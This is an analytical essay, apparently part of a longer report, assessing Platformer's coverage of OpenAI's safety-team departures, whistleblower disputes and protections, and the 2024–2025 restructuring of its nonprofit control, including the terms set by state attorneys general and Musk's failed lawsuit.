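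The departures in the second half of 2024 support Newton's argument unevenly. In August, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had taken over alignment work after Leike resigned, left for Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but expressly denied that OpenAI had failed to support it. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) shows that Kokotajlo was the source of the estimate that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks had left by then. He knew the people involved, but he was also one of the company's leading critics.

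Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, announced on October 23 that he was leaving. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for the technology, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team and reassigned its members, which fits the pattern Newton described. It is less clear whether the cause fits too, because Brundage did not say that the company had underfunded the team. Lilian Weng, who had led the safety systems team, and Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, also left in November.

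After leaving, Brundage made the kind of detailed public criticism that Newton had wanted from the whistleblowers. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he objected to OpenAI's new account of how it had released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now attributed its caution in 2019 to an outdated view of AI. Brundage argued that the gradual release had been consistent with the company's later approach, and he worried that OpenAI was requiring people to prove a danger was imminent before it would act. He needed only the public record to make this argument.

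Newton broke the news in Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded another team, mission alignment, in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. The article appeared on February 11, 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026).

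That explanation is more plausible here than it would have been for the superalignment team. Panda described the group's purpose as keeping OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values, but Platformer said its job was to promote the company's mission. Data Phoenix also said the team explained the mission to employees and the public, but gave it some responsibility for keeping OpenAI's internal operations consistent with that mission. None of these reports shows that OpenAI had cut the team's funding or that anyone resigned in protest. The exclusive was newsworthy, but it is a weak example of a company abandoning safety research.

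Later events in 2026 fit the cycle better. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported three more departures: Achiam, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar.

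The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agreed senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said these staff all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The reorganisation resembles the last step of Newton's cycle, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and a reorganisation alone does not show that OpenAI was spending less on the work.

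### What changed for whistleblowers

The Right to Warn signatories got some of what they asked for. Newton noted in his column that OpenAI had created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment agreements had required staff to give up their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing. The SEC can pay informants a share of the penalties it collects, so a waiver would remove one of the main incentives to report misconduct.

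Five senators wrote to Altman later that month, asking among other things whether OpenAI would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and how employees could raise safety concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long worked on whistleblower law, sent a separate letter about the agreements on August 1. Altman said publicly that day that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees.

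California went further with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees do not have to show that the company broke another law, which partly addresses the signatories' complaint about ordinary whistleblower protections. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

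The protection is still narrower than the signatories wanted. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but the law gives them no comparable right to tell the public or an independent research organisation.

A dispute in October 2026 showed why this limit matters. OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI defended the dismissals, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported, saying the three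 had mishandled sensitive information.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered some of the accusations and denied leaking to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their managers had approved.

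Newton would have found it harder to call the three researchers' letter opaque. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the continuing access Altman had promised in September, to avoid changes that make models' reasoning harder to monitor, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also said that staff could disagree openly about safety until the three were dismissed, which counts against a steady decline since 2024. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed that summer's petition on pacing AI development. Only four current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously. But the researchers now worried that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak, and SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who takes a concern to METR.

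## How did Platformer cover the plan to change the nonprofit's control?

Platformer ran headlines on OpenAI at three turning points in the restructuring, in September 2024, May 2025 and October 2025. Newton then assessed the restructured company in Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), published on December 11, OpenAI's tenth anniversary. He gave the new structure one sentence and spent the rest of the column on what OpenAI was choosing to build. He took no side in the main dispute about the restructuring, over how much power and money the nonprofit had lost.

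### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, the week Mira Murati resigned, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was preparing a structure in which the nonprofit's board would no longer control the for-profit arm. That month, Platformer published *OpenAI is a weird company*, with the question "What is going on over there?" in its subtitle.

OpenAI announced in December that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to ProMarket (2025), the nonprofit would go from complete control of the business to a minority stake. It could have spent its money on charitable work but would have had no authority over how OpenAI built or released its models.

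OpenAI said the change would make billions of dollars in investment possible. ProMarket contrasted this with the work of Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, who had concluded that no corporate governance mechanism can keep a company to its declared social purpose.

The nonprofit could not simply give up its control, because a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose. Investors would have to compensate it fairly, and there was no obvious way to set the price. On February 10, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a group led by Elon Musk was offering $97.4 billion. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* that nobody can literally buy a nonprofit. He took the offer to be for its assets, which were control of the for-profit arm and all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

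Altman publicly rejected the bid within hours and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*). Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and may have wanted to make the restructuring more expensive as much as he wanted to buy anything. Whatever his motive, the bid complicated OpenAI's plan, because the nonprofit would have to explain why if it accepted much less than $97.4 billion from OpenAI's own investors.

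### The reversal of May 2025

OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control on May 5, 2025. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) described the plan as a months-long effort. Platformer reported the decision in *A nonprofit will control OpenAI after all*, with a subtitle adding that "courts may still be skeptical of its new plan".

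Caution was warranted because much of the December plan had survived. OpenAI still intended to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC, which the nonprofit would now control as well as hold a large stake in. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a PBC doesn't limit investors' returns, so the plan would still remove the existing caps. It would also let OpenAI keep tens of billions of dollars in recent funding that depended on a restructuring.

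The nonprofit's "control" also meant less than it had before. In *Tuesday Links #14*, the blogger Peter Wildeford explained that the nonprofit would hold shares with extra voting power and appoint a majority of OpenAI's directors, but would no longer manage operations, leaving day-to-day decisions to executives. He wrote that this was more power than an ordinary shareholder has, but "a thinner layer of control" than full ownership. He suspected that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had told OpenAI they would not allow the original plan.

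Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had helped write a letter urging regulators to intervene, was more hostile. 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* called the concession "largely meaningless". (80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, later advertised in the issue of Platformer that carried Newton's December column.) Whitmer argued that becoming a PBC would by itself greatly weaken the nonprofit's ability to direct the business toward its charitable purpose, whoever appointed the directors.

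### The terms of October 2025

Before the deal closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. The final stake was roughly 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring* (2025). Microsoft could have blocked the deal, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Microsoft agreed to it in return for this stake and changes to its partnership with OpenAI.

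The nonprofit's stake was worth about a third more than Musk had offered in February, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board. But OpenAI's valuation had risen since then, so some of the difference came from the company's growth rather than better terms.

The attorneys general let the deal go ahead on conditions. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection". Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state. In return, he would not oppose the plan in court. Neither statement is a finding that the nonprofit received a fair price.

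The most important condition requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of profit when they make decisions about safety and security. On other matters, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as in any PBC. A committee of the nonprofit's board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety and security and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original conversion, compared the resulting structure with OpenAI's earlier one and with the December 2024 plan. The first two rows below are based on that comparison.

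| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints the directors and controls safety and security decisions |
| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above the caps | A minority stake | About 26 percent |

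Platformer's *OpenAI completes its restructuring* put the news first in its issue, ahead of ChatGPT users' questions for Altman and the launch of Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The headline is neutral on whether the nonprofit had done well.

### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

Whitmer thought better of the October deal than of the May promise, and his earlier dismissiveness gives his praise some credibility. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, he called the original proposal a "flagrant misappropriation" that would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder making generic grants. The attorneys general instead secured major concessions, which he considered a significant win for safety and oversight. But he still called it a "poignant loss" that the nonprofit no longer had exclusive control over artificial general intelligence.

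In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the value transferred away from the nonprofit at hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote "potentially" only because the break-up of the Soviet Union might have involved a larger theft. In his view, the nonprofit had exchanged strong control and a far larger financial interest for weaker control and a 26 percent stake.

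Whitmer and Mowshowitz disagree less than their language suggests, because they use different baselines. Whitmer mostly compares the outcome with what OpenAI tried to do in December 2024, and Mowshowitz mostly compares it with what the nonprofit had before. Whitmer also accepts that the nonprofit lost something relative to what it had before. The main question is how much it lost, and the financial part of that loss depends on how successful OpenAI becomes.

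As a simplified example, suppose the caps on investors' returns added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit was due everything beyond that. If OpenAI eventually earned $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rules but $130 billion with a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until earnings reach about $1.35 trillion, and increasingly worse above that.

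Mowshowitz's estimate therefore makes sense only if OpenAI has a real chance of becoming far more profitable than any company so far. Someone who thinks that very unlikely could reasonably prefer the stake. Lovely, who found the new safeguards "modest but meaningful", also thought the caps might eventually have delivered trillions to the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, argued that the nonprofit now had a direct route to large resources before artificial general intelligence arrives, which is a fair point about timing. But the caps were meant for the case where OpenAI makes its owners extraordinarily rich, and in that case the nonprofit has given up most of the money.

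The nonprofit's stake has at least grown. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a December 2026 New York Times report that the foundation is now the largest charity in the US. This doesn't answer Mowshowitz, since the nonprofit's claim under the old rules could have grown too.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) drew attention to a special "Class N" share that would let the nonprofit foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sold all its equity. She wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the arrangement as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. The share protects the mission from dilution only if the people who control it are willing to overrule the company.

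A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. California's agreement had required the foundation to add one more director who served only the nonprofit. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

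Some overlap existed before the restructuring, when a single board governed the whole enterprise, but that board's duty was to the mission. The nine shared directors now also have to consider shareholders' interests when they make company decisions that don't concern safety or security. The conflict is therefore worst when people can disagree about whether a decision is a safety matter.

### Musk's lawsuit

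Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, brought the most prominent court challenge. He claimed that Altman, Greg Brockman and others had unjustly enriched themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure. His lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity".

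The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the sum at stake at $150 billion. Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate case in which Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). Platformer's subtitle correctly described the courts as a risk to the May 2025 plan, but it was the attorneys general who got the terms changed. The jury's verdict doesn't show that 26 percent was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up.

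### Newton's "normal company"

In his December 2025 column, Newton listed OpenAI's structure among the things that had made the company strange, calling it "the world's most valuable startup, tucked somehow inside a nonprofit organization". He wrote that much of this strangeness had since faded, and that OpenAI had converted its capped-profit arm into something more normal.

That is accurate about the caps but incomplete about control, because a nonprofit still appointed the company's directors, which is not normal for a business of this size. Newton did not mention the foundation's stake or the attorneys general's conditions, so readers can't tell from the column whether he agreed with either Whitmer or Mowshowitz. The column opens with his disclosure about Anthropic, which is also a PBC.

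Newton criticized OpenAI's priorities, concluding that on most days the company seemed "more worried about user churn" than about catastrophe. He reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October while use of ChatGPT had levelled off. The head of ChatGPT wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also released Sora, an app with an endless feed of AI-generated videos, which Altman acknowledged was partly a way to pay the company's costs, and it planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT.

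He acknowledged that OpenAI still warned of new dangers, including the risk that its next models would help with cyberattacks. He also acknowledged that its latest model might respond better to users in distress. But he saw a conflict between making a chatbot safer and making it something hundreds of millions of people want to use every day. Engagement fell when OpenAI made GPT-4o less sycophantic after a rise in mental health problems among its users.

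These examples are relevant to the legal dispute, although Newton does not make the connection. The October conditions put the mission first on safety and security, but it is unclear whether a video feed or an erotic chatbot would count as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI's directors treat such products as ordinary business, they can weigh harm to users against revenue.

Newton's examples predate the restructuring, which weakens the case that the old structure would have prevented such problems. The trouble with GPT-4o came in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, four weeks before the restructuring closed. The profit caps still applied then, and the nonprofit still had full control. Mowshowitz is right that the nonprofit gave up stronger powers than it kept, but Newton's account suggests that its board was making little use of those stronger powers.
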